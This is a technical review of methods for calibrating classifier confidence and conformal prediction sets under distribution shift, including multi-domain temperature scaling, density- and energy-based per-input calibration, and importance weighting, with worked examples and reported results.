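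The method returns a prediction set of poses instead of a confidence, and the set is built to contain the true pose with probability $1 - \alpha$. A network marks 11 known points of the spacecraft in the image and gives each a probability $p$. For each calibration image, the method multiplies each point's error, in pixels, by its $p$ and keeps the largest product. It then sets a threshold $\tau$ so that this product is at most $\tau$ for about $1 - \alpha$ of the calibration images. In a new image, the method draws a circle of radius $\tau/p$ around each marked point, so $\tau = 2$ and $p = 0.5$ give a radius of 4 pixels. The prediction set contains every pose that places all 11 points inside their circles.

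Chenni and colleagues calibrated this method on rendered images and tested it on real images from SPEED+, a public collection with two kinds of real lighting. The sets contained the true pose far less often than they should have. In up to 43.5% of the test images, the method returned a set that looked valid but excluded the true pose.

They then used image-translation networks to give the rendered calibration images the textures and lighting of the real ones. The spacecraft stays in the same place in the image, so the known pose is still correct. For every $\alpha$ of 0.1 or more, the prediction sets now contained the true pose at least as often as required, and the undetected failures fell to at most 3.3% of the test images. These numbers don't show how useful the sets are, because a very large set nearly always contains the true pose.

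The translation networks learn from unlabelled real images, so this approach requires some access to the target. The translation must also preserve the geometry. The approach measures the coverage of prediction sets, not the calibration of a classifier, although the same idea applies to classifiers whenever a change of lighting doesn't change the class.

Translation of this kind does not change the viewpoint. For a classifier, engineers could instead render 3D models from new angles, because turning a mug does not change its class. The renderings would differ from photographs in texture and lighting, so the engineers would have to check that the classifier's errors on them resemble its errors on real views.

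*Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) studies models that answer questions about images and state their confidence in words. The method finds the object in an image, adds a chosen amount of noise only to that object, and trains the model to state a confidence that depends on the amount of noise. Tomani and colleagues, by contrast, measure how often the classifier is right at each noise level. Confidence assigned from the noise level alone is calibrated only if the model's accuracy falls at the assumed rate.

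### Calibrating on several real domains

Engineers who have labelled images from several sources, such as different hospitals, cameras or styles of picture, can calibrate without altering the images artificially. Researchers call each source a domain. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) trains a classifier on some domains, calibrates it on others, and tests it on a domain used in neither step.

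Their simplest method fits a single temperature to the combined calibration domains. Another method groups the calibration images into eight or nine clusters by their features and fits a temperature to each cluster. A new image gets the temperature of the nearest cluster. Neither method uses any images from the target domain, labelled or unlabelled.

The table gives the average ECE in percent on two collections. Office-Home has 65 classes in four styles, from clip art to photographs, and DomainNet has 345 classes in six styles.

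| Temperature fitted on | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.66 | 16.99 |
| The training domains | 10.45 | 16.93 |
| Other domains, one temperature | 6.80 | 7.83 |
| Other domains, one temperature per cluster | 6.98 | 6.44 |
| Labelled target images | 3.94 | 2.00 |

Calibrating on the training domains did not help on DomainNet and made results worse on Office-Home. Calibrating on other domains removed most of the avoidable error on DomainNet and over half of it on Office-Home. Averaging three versions of the method did slightly better on Office-Home, at 6.53%.

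The benefit depends on how well the calibration domains surround the target. Gong and colleagues order the styles by realism and report the lowest errors for those in the middle, such as DomainNet's sketches, where the clusters lowered the ECE from 17.1% to 3.0%. For photographs, at the realistic end, a single temperature from the other styles raised the ECE from 11.2% to 13.4%, while the clusters lowered it to 9.4%. These results agree with their theory, in which the upper bound on the error grows with the variance of the density ratio between the target and the calibration domains. This ratio is unbounded wherever the target contains images that never occur in the calibration domains.

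Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, show why one temperature for all domains can be misleading. They fitted one to ImageNet images with 75 combinations of corruption and strength, plus the uncorrupted images. The network looked well calibrated on the combined data but was much worse on individual domains, as in the earlier example of two shifts with the same confidence. Their method predicts a temperature for each image instead:

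1. Fit a separate temperature $T_k$ to the labelled images of each domain $k$.
2. Compute the network's features $\phi(x)$ for every image, and find the weights $\theta$ that minimise $\sum_k \sum_{x \in k} (\theta^\top \phi(x) - T_k)^2$, so that the features predict the temperature of the image's domain.
3. For a new image $x$, divide the logits by the predicted temperature $\theta^\top \phi(x)$.

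The method requires the domain of each calibration image, but not that of a new image. The next table gives a 50-layer ResNet's average ECE, in percent, on domains that Yu and colleagues did not use for calibration.

| Images | No correction | One temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ImageNet images | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
| Microscope images of cells | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 |
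| Photographs of landmarks | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |

The cell images give the strongest evidence. They come from different laboratory experiments, and four experiments were enough to calibrate the network on 14 others. The ImageNet test is easier than it looks because the calibration domains had the weakest and strongest corruptions, and the test domains had the same corruptions at strengths in between.

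Yu and colleagues also give an upper bound on the error in a new domain, similar in form to the earlier bound on a classifier's target error. Its distance term measures how far the new domain's inputs are from the closest mixture of known domains. This distance is zero if the new domain is such a mixture, but for an entirely new kind of image it can be so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

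Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, use calibration across domains to find out whether a classifier relies on unreliable features. Suppose a classifier gives some patients a 0.9 probability of illness, and 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital but 95% in another. The features behind that prediction are evidently related to illness differently in the two hospitals. For example, the classifier may have learned to recognise marks that technicians put on X-rays.

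Wald and colleagues prove a theorem for linear classifiers with two classes and normally distributed features. Let $d$ be the number of features whose relation to the label changes between domains. If a classifier is calibrated on more than $2d$ sufficiently varied domains, it gives all those features zero weight, so it is also calibrated on every other domain of the same kind. The number of domains needed therefore grows linearly with the number of unreliable features, not exponentially as the $2^D$ argument might suggest, but 1,000 such features would still require more than 2,000 domains. The theorem also assumes unlimited data from each domain, and they regard it as motivation for their methods, not as a full justification.

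One of these methods changes isotonic regression so that it minimises the error on the worst domain instead of the average error:

$$\min_{z}\; \max_{e}\; \frac{1}{N_e} \sum_{i=1}^{N_e} \big(z(f_{e,i}) - y_{e,i}\big)^2$$

Here $z$ is the non-decreasing function to be fitted, $f_{e,i}$ is the prediction for image $i$ of domain $e$, $y_{e,i}$ is the outcome (0 or 1), and $N_e$ is the number of images in the domain. Another method retrains the top layers of the network with a penalty for miscalibration in each domain.

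Their main results measure accuracy, not ECE. On satellite images labelled by land use, accuracy in the worst region of the unseen test data was 32.6% for the original network, 33.1% after ordinary isotonic regression on all domains combined, 37.2% after the worst-domain version and 44.2% after retraining. So calibrating across domains can improve the predictions themselves, but these numbers don't show how well calibrated the classifier was in the new regions.

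### Adding unrelated images

Unrelated images, which belong to none of the classifier's classes, are much cheaper than labelled images from several domains and need no labels from experts. Kim and Kwon used them in a 2024 calibrator that sets a separate temperature for each image. Roschewitz and colleagues suspected that its good results might be due more to the unrelated images than to its formula, so they added the same images to the calibration sets of standard methods such as temperature scaling and isotonic regression.

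The images came from Textures, a public collection of photographs of surface patterns, and made up about a tenth of the calibration set. No class is right for a texture, so high confidence in any class is a mistake. A simple calibrator can count every texture as a wrong prediction. If a calibration set contains 100 ordinary images with confidence 0.7, of which 70 are classified correctly, adding 20 textures that also received 0.7 lowers the corrected confidence to 70/120, or about 0.58.

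Like noise, the textures supply uncertain cases without imitating a new viewpoint or background. They can help only at the confidence levels the network assigns them, and getting the right amount of correction depends on how many the engineer adds. A calibrator fitted on too many textures would be underconfident on images that belong to one of the classes. The argument for unrelated images is therefore empirical. Roschewitz and colleagues found that they were the most effective addition for a single network under real shifts.

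Unlabelled images related to the task can also help, but only during training. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem (2020) trained ten networks, then trained a single network to reproduce their average prediction on both the training images and additional unlabelled ones. For an animal classifier, the additional images were everyday photographs. The ten networks' predictions tend to differ on unfamiliar images, so their average is less confident there, and the single network can learn this lower confidence from the unlabelled images. However, they found that ordinary temperature scaling gave the best results overall among the methods that run only one network. Averaging ten calibrated networks did better still, but required ten times the computation for every prediction.

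## Adjusting confidence for each input

A calibrator that receives only the confidence must treat familiar and unfamiliar images the same way, even if the network is right far more often on the familiar ones. Several methods from 2023 and 2024 therefore also measure how unfamiliar each image is and lower the confidence further when it is unlike the training data. They need neither a batch of new inputs nor labelled images from other domains.

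Adjusting confidence for each input relies on networks being more overconfident on unfamiliar images. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 504 ImageNet networks. For each network, it compared accuracy on the fifth of images with the closest neighbours in feature space and the fifth with the most distant (the isolated images), after matching the two groups by confidence. The difference was significant for over 80% of the networks (72% after correcting for multiple tests), and most networks were less accurate on the isolated images. Temperature scaling hardly changed this. Overfitting may be part of the cause. In one analysis, accuracy on isolated images was 31.7 percentage points higher in the training set than in held-out data, compared with 0.6 points for images with close neighbours.

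### Density-aware calibration

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, measure unfamiliarity at several layers of the network, because the earlier layers hold information that the logits have lost. Their method, density-aware calibration, works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the frozen network. At each chosen layer, average the features over all positions in the image, scale the resulting vector to length 1, and store it.
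2. Compute the same vectors for the new image $x$. At each layer $l$, measure the Euclidean distance to every stored vector, and let $s_l$ be the $k$-th smallest distance.
3. Combine the distances into a temperature for this image:

$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l\, s_l, \qquad w_l \ge 0$$

4. Divide the image's logits by $S(x)$ and apply the softmax.

The value of $k$ was 50 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, where only 1% of the training images were stored. The developer fits the weights on an ordinary calibration set by minimising the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the true labels. Because the weights can't be negative, a greater distance can only lower the confidence. The order of the classes stays the same, and the developer can pass the rescaled logits to another calibrator, such as temperature scaling.

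Suppose a network has two chosen layers with fitted weights $w_0$ = 0.5, $w_1$ = 1 and $w_2$ = 2, and gives two images the same logits, 4, 2 and 1. The distances are made up:

| Image | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Temperature | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.5 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 1.0 | 0.844 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 + 0.50 + 1.00 = 2.0 | 0.629 |

Ordinary temperature scaling would return the same confidence for both.

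The calibration set contains no shifted images, so the weights depend on differences among ordinary ones. The fitted weights are large if the network is more overconfident on calibration images with distant neighbours. The formula then extrapolates linearly to distances greater than any in the calibration set. In the experiments, a few layers received most of the weight, and the logits were never among them.

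### Proximity, atypicality and energy

Xiong and colleagues use only the features just before the network's last layer. They define an image's proximity as $D = e^{-\bar{d}}$, where $\bar{d}$ is its average distance to its ten nearest neighbours in the calibration set. Proximity is close to 1 in crowded regions and falls towards 0 in empty ones. Instead of computing a temperature, they estimate how often the network is right at each combination of confidence $\hat{p}$ and proximity:

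$$P(\text{right} \mid \hat{p}, D) = \frac{f_{\text{right}}(\hat{p}, D)}{f_{\text{right}}(\hat{p}, D) + r\, f_{\text{wrong}}(\hat{p}, D)}$$

Here $f_{\text{right}}$ and $f_{\text{wrong}}$ are smoothed densities of the right and wrong predictions in the calibration set, and $r$ is the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of right ones. If the network is right 80% of the time, $r$ is 0.25. At a point where $f_{\text{right}}$ is 2 and $f_{\text{wrong}}$ is 6, the corrected confidence is 2/(2 + 1.5) = 0.57.

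For calibrators with stepwise outputs, such as isotonic regression, they instead sort the predictions into bins by confidence and proximity, then shift each confidence in a bin by half the gap between the bin's accuracy and its average confidence. In a bin with average confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.50, each confidence drops by 0.10. They correct only half the gap because a small bin gives a noisy estimate of it. Neither version assumes that distant images are less reliable, and the correction raises their confidence if the calibration data show the opposite.

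Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, replace neighbours with a statistical model of each class. They fit a normal distribution to the training features of every class, with separate means and one shared covariance matrix, and define the atypicality of an image as

$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(x \mid y)$$

An image is atypical if even the best-fitting class makes it improbable. The corrected probabilities satisfy

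$$\log P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \phi(a(x)) \log P(y \mid x) + S_y + \text{constant}$$

where $\phi$ is a quadratic function of the atypicality and $S_y$ is a fitted score for each class. The factor $\phi$ works like the inverse of a temperature, so $\phi$ = 0.5 has the same effect as a temperature of 2. The class scores can change the predicted label, which raised overall accuracy when some classes were rare in training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also prove, for logistic regression on normally distributed inputs and under certain conditions, that overconfidence grows with atypicality.

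Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, need no stored features. They compute the energy of an image from its logits:

$$F(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}$$

Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged but lowers the energy by 10. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.844 and an energy of −4.17, while logits of 14, 12 and 11 give the same confidence but an energy of −14.17. The energy therefore captures the overall size of the logits, which the confidence does not. Images that the network classifies correctly tend to have lower energy.

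Kim and Kwon fit one normal distribution to the energies of correctly classified calibration images, and another to those of misclassified and unrelated images. The temperature for a new image is

$$T(x) = T_{\text{TS}} - \theta_1 P_{\text{correct}}(F(x)) + \theta_2 P_{\text{incorrect}}(F(x))$$

where $T_{\text{TS}}$ is the ordinary fitted temperature and the two densities show how common the image's energy is in each group. With $T_{\text{TS}}$ = 1.5, $\theta_1$ = 2 and $\theta_2$ = 4, densities of 0.30 and 0.05 give a temperature of 1.1, while densities of 0.02 and 0.20 give 2.26. In the version that Roschewitz and colleagues describe, the target for an unrelated image is zero for every class. Probabilities have to sum to one, so the squared error on these images is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly.

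### What the developers reported in 2023 and 2024

The table gives a main result from each paper, as an ECE in percent. Most of the networks were already several years old at the time, and the tests differ too much to rank the methods.

| Method | Test images | Network | No correction | Temperature scaling | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density-aware, plus temperature scaling | Corrupted ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 10.50 | 4.47 | 3.48 |
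| Proximity-informed, plus temperature scaling | iNaturalist, no shift | ResNet-50 | 4.85 | 2.03 | 0.70 |
| Atypicality-based | Most atypical fifth of ImageNet, no shift | ResNet-152 | 8.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Energy-based | Corrupted ImageNet | DenseNet-201 | 6.99 | 5.49 | 4.92 |
| Energy-based | Artworks and other renditions of ImageNet classes | DenseNet-201 | 26.84 | 24.35 | 15.22 |

Tomani and colleagues combined density-aware calibration with five calibrators on 12 networks. It lowered the average ECE on corrupted images in 59 of the 60 combinations, though usually by a modest amount. Adding it to temperature scaling reduced the mean ECE over the 12 networks from 7.3% to 6.1%. On one vision transformer, temperature scaling alone raised the ECE from 3.78% to 4.23%, and adding density-aware calibration brought it back down to 3.80%.

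The proximity and atypicality results in the table come from test images drawn from the same source as the calibration set, so they show that these methods help with rare images, a milder problem than a shift. Xiong and colleagues also report consistent improvements on corrupted images and sketches. On a text dataset whose test set came from other domains, their method lowered the ECE after temperature scaling from 1.70% to 1.22%, but raised the ECE after isotonic regression from 0.88% to 1.43%.

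Kim and Kwon's largest gains are on artworks, sketches and photographs chosen to mislead classifiers. On the artworks, the corrected confidence is still unreliable, with an ECE of 15%. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the energy. The calibration set for ImageNet included 3,500 unrelated images and 12,500 ordinary ones. When Kim and Kwon left out the unrelated images, the ECE on corrupted ImageNet was the same as with temperature scaling for both networks tested (5.49% and 5.57%). This supports Roschewitz and colleagues' suspicion that much of the improvement comes from the unrelated images. On CIFAR-10, the energy alone lowered one network's ECE from 9.30% to 5.44%, and adding the unrelated images lowered it further to 4.47%.

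### Where distance and error come apart

Distance in feature space measures how unusual an image is to the network, not how likely the network is to be wrong. Suppose the unfamiliar image in the worked example shows a mug from above, and the network is right on 90% of such views with those logits. Density-aware calibration lowers the confidence from 0.84, which is 0.06 too low, to 0.63, which is 0.27 too low. Now suppose the familiar image shows a doormat among folded laundry, and the network labels it "handkerchief". If the network is right on only 30% of such images, the confidence of 0.84 is 0.54 too high, but the calibrator does not lower it because the distances are short.

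This second kind of failure is likely to be common, because training pushes images that the network labels alike towards the same region of feature space. A background that makes the network mistake a doormat for a handkerchief probably gives the image features like those of real handkerchiefs, so the image has many close neighbours. Feature distance did not separate unfamiliar animal breeds from familiar ones in Su and colleagues' experiment, which is direct evidence of this failure. Features from a network with broader training did better, so the failure is partly due to the representation and not to distance as such.

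Corrupted images are a favourable test for these methods. Noise and blur change the features from the earliest layers onwards and also make the network less accurate, so distance and error rise together. An ordinary object seen from a new angle still has ordinary textures and edges, so features in the early layers may change little. Tomani and colleagues used only the 200 ObjectNet classes that ImageNet lacks, on which every prediction is wrong. Density-aware calibration only slightly improved the use of confidence to distinguish these images from ImageNet photographs, raising the AUC from 0.849 to 0.855. This test doesn't show how well the method calibrates confidence for known objects seen from new viewpoints.

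Even among ordinary images, the benefit depends on the network and the measure of distance. For the Xception network, adding density-aware calibration to temperature scaling lowered the ECE only from 8.81% to 8.79% and left the Brier score the same to four decimals, presumably because the fitted weights were close to zero. But for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, combining density-aware calibration with a flexible calibrator raised the ECE from 11.0% to 15.0%. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured atypicality by the distance to the five nearest neighbours instead of by class distributions, their method lost its advantage over temperature scaling on the most atypical fifth of ImageNet for ResNet-152 (3.7% against 3.6%).

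Using two measures of unfamiliarity also doesn't necessarily work better than using one. When Kim and Kwon added density-aware calibration to their own method, the ECE fell from 11.92% to 8.99% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, but rose from 5.98% to 7.81% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.96% to 5.72% on ImageNet.

When a shifted image is more unfamiliar than anything in the calibration set, the correction depends on the shape of the formula rather than on data. The density-aware temperature keeps rising linearly. With proximity bins, the correction stays at the value for the outermost bin. In the energy formula, both densities approach zero at extreme energies, so the temperature returns to that of ordinary temperature scaling for the most unfamiliar images. The quadratic function in the atypicality formula eventually turns around or crosses zero, so it could raise the confidence again or even reverse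 the order of the classes. Engineers can limit this risk by capping the atypicality at the largest value in the calibration set.

### Using a vision-language model as a second opinion

A separate model with broader training can provide information that the classifier's own features lack. CLIP and similar vision-language models classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. The raw similarities make poor probabilities because they are nearly equal for all classes, and a temperature fitted on source data often calibrates shifted images poorly.

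To predict a classifier's accuracy without labels, Li and colleagues (2026) fit a new temperature for CLIP to each test set. They choose the temperature that brings CLIP's probabilities closest on average to the classifier's. They then average the two models' probabilities for each image, weighting each model by its confidence, and score the image by how well the classifier's probabilities agree with this average.

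Suppose a classifier choosing between only two classes, "doormat" and "handkerchief", labels a picture of a doormat "handkerchief" with confidence 0.91. If CLIP's rescaled probability for "handkerchief" is 0.80, the score is 0.79. If CLIP instead gives "doormat" 0.80, the score drops to 0.56, even if the image lies close to real handkerchiefs in the classifier's feature space. The two models may still make the same mistake, for example if the same background misleads both. CLIP's temperature also depends on the classifier's confidence, which Li and colleagues note is typically somewhat too high under shift.

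They tested the method with CLIP and with SigLIP, a similar model, on natural and artificial shifts. With CLIP, it gave the most accurate estimates on 6 of 18 test sets and the lowest error on average. These tests measure how well the scores predict accuracy over a whole test set. To use a score as the confidence for a single image, an engineer would still have to calibrate it, and that calibration could also fail under a new shift.

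## Reweighting the calibration set towards the new inputs

Engineers can often collect unlabelled target images easily, because a camera produces them as soon as it is in use. Calibrators that measure distance to the training data don't use these images, but importance weighting does. If half of the target images show odd angles but only a fifth of the calibration images do, engineers can give the calibration images with odd angles more weight when they fit the correction.

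Let $p$ be the density of source inputs, $q$ that of target inputs, and $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ the density ratio. For any loss $\ell(x, y)$, such as the penalty that temperature scaling minimises, the average over the target is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] = \int q(x) \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ell(x, y)\,dx = \int p(x)\,w(x) \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ell(x, y)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_p[w\,\ell]$$

The first step uses the source's $p(y \mid x)$ for the target, so it needs the covariate shift assumption. The second replaces $q(x)$ with $p(x)\,w(x)$, which works only if every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. If both conditions hold, a weighted average over labelled source images equals the average over target images, which have no labels.

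In the earlier example, odd angles rose from 20% to 50% of a group of pictures with confidence 0.8. The weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for odd angles and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for ordinary views. The classifier is right on 40% of odd angles and 90% of ordinary views, so its weighted source accuracy is 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.9 = 0.65, which equals its accuracy on the target.

### Fitting a temperature with estimated weights

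Engineers don't know the two densities, but they can get the ratio from a domain classifier. Suppose they train one on $n$ source images and $m$ target images, and it gives image $x$ a probability $c(x)$ of coming from the target. If that probability is correct, Bayes' rule gives

$$w(x) = \frac{n}{m} \cdot \frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)}$$

With 10,000 source images and 2,000 target images, an image with $c(x) = 0.5$ has a weight of 5. The engineers then choose the temperature that minimises the weighted penalty

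$$-\frac{1}{\sum_i w(x_i)} \sum_{i} w(x_i) \log\, \text{softmax}(\mathbf{z}_i / T)_{y_i}$$

The factor $n/m$ cancels here, so only the relative weights matter. Suppose there are two classes and every image in the group above has logits 4 and 0. Without weights, the best temperature is 2.89, which gives a confidence of 0.80. With weights, the best temperature is 6.46, which gives a confidence of 0.65.

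In 2020, Park and colleagues published a method that combines such weights with a temperature. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) describes importance weighting as the mainstream approach to calibration under covariate shift, but criticises it as unstable when the density ratio is large.

One source of instability is a poorly calibrated domain classifier. If it returns a probability of 0.99 when 0.9 would be right, the odds are 99 instead of 9, and the image's weight is 11 times too large. Tibshirani and colleagues found that a random forest sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they limited its output to between 0.01 and 0.99.

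### How unequal weights shrink the calibration set

Even perfect weights have a cost. If a few images have very large weights, the weighted average depends almost entirely on them. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues also use, measures this with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $n$ when the weights are equal and 1 when one image has all the weight. Since the weights average 1 over the source, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is close to $n / \mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$ for a large enough sample.

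Take independent normal coordinates with variance 1, whose means differ by 0.3 between source and target. For one coordinate, the average squared weight is $e^{0.3^2} = 1.094$. For independent coordinates these averages multiply, so 100 coordinates give $e^{9}$, or about 8,100:

| Coordinates | Average squared weight | Effective size of 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 9,139 |
| 10 | 2.46 | 4,066 |
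| 50 | 90 | 111 |
| 100 | 8,103 | 1.2 |

A difference of 0.3 hardly matters in one dimension, but the same difference in each of 100 dimensions reduces 10,000 labelled images to the equivalent of about one. The earlier shift of 0.05 in each of 3,072 coordinates leaves the equivalent of about five.

Applying the formula to the weights of an actual sample of 10,000 usually gives a few dozen instead of 1.2. This is misleadingly high, because such a sample usually lacks the rare images with the largest weights. The two means are 3 apart, and along the line between them, the most extreme of 10,000 source images typically lies about 3.8 from the source mean. About a fifth of the target images lie further out than that, and the calibration set has no comparable images.

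A shorter representation makes the weights easier to estimate, but it doesn't necessarily make them more equal. In this example, the weight depends only on the sum of the 100 coordinates. An engineer who knew this could estimate the weights from that sum alone, but the effective sample size would still be 1.2. The effective sample size increases only if the representation loses part of the shift, which is safe if that part doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy at a given confidence.

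Weighting works much better when the shift has a simple, known cause. Tibshirani and colleagues show that if only the distribution of some low-dimensional variable has changed, the engineer can compute the weights from that variable alone. Suppose the share of night pictures rises from 10% to 40%, but the pictures within each group, night and day, look the same as before. The weights are 4 for night and 0.67 for day, and the average squared weight is 2. The 10,000 images have an effective sample size of 5,000, regardless of how many pixels each one has.

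### When the source has no similar images

Reweighting cannot add a view of a doormat from above if no calibration image shows one. The density ratio is then infinite for the new images and zero for all the old ones. In practice, the engineer may still get weights that look reasonable.

Afrin and Shihab encountered this with their language models that grade answers. They compared ordinary and weighted Platt scaling, a calibrator that adjusts a score with a slope and an intercept. They first checked their method on a simulated covariate shift in which source and target overlapped. The model gave low scores to answers that were correct 75% of the time and high scores to answers that were correct 25% of the time, a pattern that Platt scaling can't fit. The source contained mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones. Weighting lowered the Brier score on the target from 0.324 to 0.256,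 about the same as with the true weights (0.257). In a milder simulated shift, where Platt scaling could fit the pattern reasonably well, weighting made almost no difference.

On real changes of task, weighting had no effect, and the Brier score was 0.362 with and without it. The domain classifier typically separated source texts from target texts perfectly, with a median AUC of 1.0, yet the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. The source texts were all about equally unlike the target, and after the researchers capped the largest weights and rescaled the rest, every text had nearly the same weight. A high effective sample size can therefore mean either no shift or no overlap. The domain classifier's AUC distinguishes the two cases because it is near 0.5 without a shift and near 1 without overlap.

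### Prediction sets and their coverage guarantee

Engineers can also use weights to correct a prediction set. Conformal prediction builds such sets so that they contain the true label with a chosen probability $1 - \alpha$, called the coverage. The spacecraft example used a version for poses. For a classifier, a simple version works as follows:

1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits an image badly, such as $s(x, y) = 1 - p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the classifier's probability for label $y$.
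2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the $n$ calibration images.
3. Sort these scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the threshold is infinite.
4. For a new image, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 999 calibration images and $\alpha$ = 0.1, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the prediction set contains every label whose predicted probability is at least 0.3.

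The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the score of its true label is equally likely to have any rank among the $n + 1$ scores. It is therefore among the $k$ smallest with probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1 - \alpha$. If there are no ties, the coverage is also at most $1 - \alpha + 1/(n+1)$. Both bounds hold even if the classifier is bad, but a bad classifier produces large sets.

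Under a shift, the symmetry fails. If the target contains more difficult images, their true labels tend to have higher scores, and the sets miss them more often than intended. Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee for covariate shifts by giving each calibration score a share of the total weight:

$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the new image. Its share, $w(x)$ divided by the same total, is assigned to an infinite score because its true label is unknown. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated shares reach $1 - \alpha$.

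An invented example with ten calibration images shows the difference. Eight images show ordinary views and have a weight of 0.625 each, and two show odd angles and have a weight of 2.5 each. The new image also shows an odd angle, so the total weight is 8 × 0.625 + 2 × 2.5 + 2.5 = 12.5. The required coverage is 70%.

| View | Score of the true label | Accumulated share, equal weights | Accumulated share, density-ratio weights |
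|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Odd | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Odd | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The accumulated share reaches 0.70 at a score of 0.45 with equal weights and at 0.85 with density-ratio weights. Suppose the classifier gives the new image probabilities of 0.60 for "handkerchief", 0.25 for "doormat" and 0.10 for "towel". Their scores are 0.40, 0.75 and 0.90, so the ordinary set contains only "handkerchief", while the weighted set also contains "doormat".

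If the engineer required 90% coverage, the weighted shares of the ten images would fall short, because they add up to only 0.80. The threshold would be infinite, and the set would contain every label. The guarantee still holds under a severe shift because such sets always include the true label, but they are useless. In the example with 100 coordinates, about a fifth of the target images would get such a set at 90% coverage, even with 10,000 calibration images and the true weights.

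Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Each input has only five numbers, and the output is a noise level, so the method returns an interval instead of a set of labels. They simulated a covariate shift and aimed for 90% coverage. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of the unshifted measurements and 82.2% of the shifted ones. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the true ratio and 91.0% with an estimated one. Coverage varied more between splits than it did without a shift, and when they used the true ratio, the smaller effective sample size fully explained the increase. These are good results, but five-dimensional inputs are a much easier case than images.

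### Finding a threshold without the density ratio

For images, estimating the density ratio is the hardest part of the method. *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step by learning a threshold $h(x)$ that varies from image to image. For image classifiers, $h$ is a linear function of the network's features.

They start from the pinball loss, which depends on the gap between the threshold and the true label's score. The loss is $1 - \alpha$ times the gap if the threshold is below the score, and $\alpha$ times the gap if it is above. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a threshold that is too low therefore has nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. The single threshold with the smallest average loss is the one that 90% of the images' scores fall below.

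Minimising this loss on source images would give the right coverage only for the source. Joshi and colleagues therefore add a second term, which draws a multiple of the threshold, $\beta h$, towards the density ratio. The squared distance between the two can be expanded as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\beta h - w)^2\big] = \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_p[h^2] - 2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[h] + \mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$$

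The middle term uses the importance-weighting identity, $\mathbb{E}_p[w h] = \mathbb{E}_q[h]$. The last term doesn't depend on $h$ or $\beta$, so it can be dropped. The other two are averages of $h^2$ over source images and of $h$ over target images. Both can be computed from unlabelled images without knowing $w$ for any of them. The method chooses $h$ and $\beta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\text{pinball loss}] + \lambda\left(\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_p[h^2] - 2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[h]\right)$$

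where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. According to the theory, $\lambda$ should be larger when there are many unlabelled images for each labelled one.

To see why this leads to coverage on the target, imagine changing the best $h$ slightly in the direction of $w$. The average pinball loss then changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[w\,(\mathbf{1}[s \le h] - (1-\alpha))\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[s \le h]$ is 1 if the set contains the true label and 0 otherwise. By the same identity, this rate is the coverage on the target minus $1 - \alpha$. At the minimum it has to balance the effect of the second term, and Joshi and colleagues prove that the balance leaves the target coverage at $1 - \alpha$ or higher.

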